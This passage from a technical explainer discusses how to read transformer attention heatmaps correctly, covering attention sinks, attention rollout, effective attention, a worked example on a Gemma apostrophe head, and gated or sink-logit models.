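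The test also scores each grammatical relation only on words that have it, so a head that links direct objects to verbs is scored for that relation on direct objects, where it is usually active. At an adverb, the same head may give [SEP] nearly all its attention, and the largest remaining weight may be 0.01. A rescaled heatmap would make that weight look like a grammatical link. One can avoid this and keep the plot readable by hiding the sink's column, leaving the other weights unscaled, and showing the sink's weight in a separate strip beside the plot.

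### Attention rollout

By the middle layers, each position contains information from many words, so one layer's weights don't show which input words matter. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix $\bar A^{(l)}$, mixes this equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the results:

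$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ sums the weights of all paths from input token $j$ to position $i$ in the last layer, where the weight of a path is the product of the weights of its steps. In the verb experiment, rollout's correlation with the importance scores rose from 0.32 in the first layer to 0.71 in the last, compared with 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer. On a smaller version of BERT that classified the sentiment of sentences, rollout had almost no advantage. Its last-layer correlation with another importance measure, based on gradients, was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

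In a model with a causal mask, multiplying the layers compounds the effect of the sink. BOS attends only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. If every later position gives BOS a weight of $s$ in each of $L$ layers, the share left for all the other tokens is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{s}{2}\right)^L$$

| Average attention to BOS | Left for other tokens after 12 layers | After 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
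| 0.3 | 14% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 0.000008% |

A moderate sink in each layer is therefore enough for rollout to attribute almost the whole output to BOS. Abnar and Zuidema warn that a causal mask biases rollout towards the first tokens, and recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to. That would remove the bias caused by the mask, but much of the problem would remain because a sink gets far more attention than the mask alone would give it.

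The equal mix with the identity matrix makes this worse. It gives a layer's attention output as much weight as the vector already in the residual stream, which is badly wrong for a resting head. In the earlier example, BOS had an attention weight of 0.85 and contributed a vector of length 0.17, while the lengths for all four tokens summed to 0.81. If the residual stream there has length 10, BOS supplies about 1.6% of the summed lengths, but rollout would give it 42.5%.

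*AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on models that generate text. On a question-answering test, rollout picked out the right part of the passage with an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes attention to each token and measures the effect on the prediction. On images, rollout highlighted the last two patches, which the paper suggests may be due to the causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema had expected a bias towards the first tokens instead. Rollout also ignores which answer the model prefers, so its low scores can't be put down to sinks alone.

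Researchers still use the method. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer and describes it as a fairly direct readout of how information reaches [CLS]. That is true only if attention weights track the information that heads move, and at a sink they may not. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) is more careful, explaining that words such as "influence" refer to the rollout calculation and not to what happens to the model's hidden vectors.

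### Comparing runs with and without BOS

The same head can produce different heatmaps for the same sentence, depending on whether the program adds a BOS token. Without BOS, the first word often becomes the sink. If that word is "Paris", a reader who doesn't know that BOS is missing may conclude that the head is tracking the city.

In a model whose sinks depend on BOS, such as Mistral, the stripe mostly disappears instead. The heatmaps may then look richer, but the model may be predicting badly, and the links they show may not exist in normal use.

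The input should therefore have the same special tokens as the training data. If the training format is unknown, comparing the loss on the same text with and without BOS usually indicates whether the model was trained with it. Anyone who subtracts one heatmap from another should also match the columns by word, because adding BOS moves every word one place to the right.

### Effective attention

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, introduced effective attention, the correction that Kobayashi and colleagues compared with their own measure. To see what it removes, put the vectors $f(x_j)$, which are the values after the output projection, into a matrix $T$ with one row per token. A row of attention weights $a$ then gives the output $aT$. In BERT, the values in each head have 64 dimensions, so with more than 64 tokens there must be some nonzero row $u$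 for which

$$uT = 0 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad (a+u)\,T = aT$$

The weights $a$ and $a+u$ differ but produce the same output. Brunner and colleagues prove that, for slightly longer texts, such alternatives exist in general even if all the weights must be positive and sum to 1. Infinitely many heatmaps then produce the same output.

Each attention row splits into two orthogonal parts, $a = a^{\parallel} + a^{\perp}$, where $a^{\parallel}T = 0$. Effective attention is $a^{\perp}$.

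For example, a head with one-dimensional values might give BOS, "green" and "tea" the values 0.1, 3 and 4, and the weights 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Its output is 0.09 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.43. The effective weights, about 0.002, 0.052 and 0.069, give the same output without the BOS stripe in the heatmap.

Brunner and colleagues applied this correction to the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study. The peak of attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared, as did the sharp peak at punctuation in the last few layers. In one head, the correction also revealed a link that the raw heatmap had obscured, from the verb "make" to a "them" 48 positions away. The verb's object was another "them", and Brunner and colleagues read both pronouns as referring to the children of military families. They caution against concluding much from a single case.

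Sun and Marasović tested the method more widely, using Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier of heatmap patterns. In four of their five tasks, the share of heatmaps with purely vertical stripes fell by more than half, for example from 31.8% to 13.0% for paraphrases. In the fifth, the sentiment task, it fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%.

The result for paraphrases is surprising. Raw and effective attention are normally identical below 64 tokens, and Brunner and colleagues report an average length of 58 tokens for the development set of the same collection, so most of these heatmaps shouldn't have changed. If Sun and Marasović padded every input to their maximum of 128 tokens, that could explain the difference, since padding adds rows to $T$.

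Sun and Marasović also found that effective attention reduced the weight on [SEP] and punctuation but left [CLS] almost unchanged, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues found small contributions from all of these tokens. The results may not conflict, because Sun and Marasović studied the last layer of models trained for classification, where [CLS] has a special role, while Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT before such training.

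Effective attention has limits for reading heatmaps. It depends on text length, so a [SEP] stripe can remain in a 50-token passage and vanish in a 128-token one even if the norm of the [SEP] token's value vector is equally small in both. Effective weights can also be negative or greater than 1, and calculating them requires a matrix decomposition for every head and every text.

A less obvious problem is that effective attention can misplace the weight it keeps. In the example, "green" had a larger raw weight than "tea" and contributed more to the output, but "tea" has the larger effective weight. For each row, there is a vector $w_i$ such that the effective weight on token $j$ is

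$$a^{\perp}_{ij} = w_i \cdot f(x_j)$$

Two tokens with the same value vector therefore get the same effective weight, even if the head attended to only one of them. The new link to "them" in Brunner and colleagues' example could be partly due to this. In a model with a causal mask, the calculation could also give weight to later tokens, unless one repeats it for each row using only the tokens visible from that position.

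Multiplying the attention weight by the vector's length ignores the vector's direction, but it avoids these problems because it works for texts of any length and never assigns a contribution to a token that receives no attention.

### Reading one head step by step

The apostrophe head in the first layer of Gemma 7B is a good test of careful heatmap reading. It attends to BOS unless the previous token is an apostrophe, a behavior Barbero and colleagues compare to an "if-else" statement in a program.

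Suppose the text is "the cat's tail" and the tokenizer splits it into BOS, "the", "cat", an apostrophe, "s" and "tail". The following numbers are invented, but they have the pattern that Barbero and colleagues describe. The BOS value has length 0.2, the apostrophe's has length 6, and the others have length 2:

| Attending position | Weight on BOS | Weight on apostrophe | Contribution of BOS | Contribution of apostrophe | Other contributions |
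|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "s" | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 5.52 | 0.06 |
| "tail" | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The raw heatmap has a stripe at BOS with one gap, at "s". A reader could easily call this a sink head and move on. Five steps give a better reading:

1. Check the tokenization. The plot should include BOS, because Gemma expects it. The apostrophe also has to be a separate token, since the head might not respond to a token such as "'s". The column labels are reliable here, unlike in later layers, because no earlier head has moved information between positions.

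2. Show the sink's share separately for each position. Here it is 0.05 at "s" and 0.95 at "tail", so the head is active at one and resting at the other. An average over positions would hide this.

3. Plot weight times value length, with the same colour scale for every head in the layer. The BOS column nearly disappears, and the apostrophe's cell at "s" becomes by far the darkest. If the BOS column stayed dark, the sink might be broadcasting a vector to many positions.

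4. Measure the length of the head's output at each position and compare it with other heads in the layer. At "s" the output has a length of at least 5.45, whatever directions the vectors have, and at "tail" it can't exceed 0.33. This step also catches outputs that are small because contributions cancel, and idle heads without a strong sink, such as those that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found.

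5. Ablate the head, separately at positions after an apostrophe and at all the others, and compare the change in the model's predictions. If the reading is right, nearly all the effect should come from the positions after an apostrophe. BOS should stay in place throughout.

The ablation needs text with plenty of apostrophes. On formal reports with few contractions or possessives, the head would look idle almost everywhere, much as the code head in Llama 2 did on Wikipedia. Barbero and colleagues add that the head may behave this way only on inputs like those in training, because attention tends to spread out as the context gets longer.

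The first three steps need just one run of the model, and they are enough to correct most misreadings of a single plot. Testing whether the model's predictions depend on the head requires the ablation.

### Models with sink logits or gates

In models with a sink logit, such as gpt-oss, a plot can include an extra column for the attention missing from each row, which is one minus the row's sum. Without this column, a resting head's row looks almost blank on a fixed colour scale, which is accurate. But if the software rescales each row to sum to one, three weights of 0.02 become 0.33 each, and the head appears to attend evenly to everything.

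Gated attention needs more care, because the head can rest without any trace in the heatmap. The weights still sum to 1, but the gate can then shrink the output. A row of (0.8, 0.2) looks active even if the gate is at 0.02. For a gate with a separate entry for each output coordinate, the contribution of token $j$ at position $i$ is

$$a_{ij}\, W_O\,(g_i \odot v_j)$$

where $g_i$ contains the gate's values at position $i$. The length of this vector is the right quantity to plot. Gate values in Qiu and colleagues' best model were low on average, so raw weights would often make its heads look far more active than they are. When a gate is nearly closed, the weights also have little effect on the loss, so training has little reason to put them anywhere in particular. An orderly pattern in such a row may mean very little.

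A stripe that remains in a gated model is worth checking, because gating increased the number of broadcast-like sinks in the vision transformer Fesser and colleagues trained. If gating has the same effect in language models, a reader used to ignoring stripes in Llama could overlook a real contribution in a gated model.

Bricken and Pehlevan suggest that rescaling every value vector to the same length, as they did in one of their GPT-2 models, would also make heatmaps easier to read. A weight of 0.9 would then always mean a larger contribution than a weight of 0.1, at least before the output projection, which can still stretch some vectors more than others.
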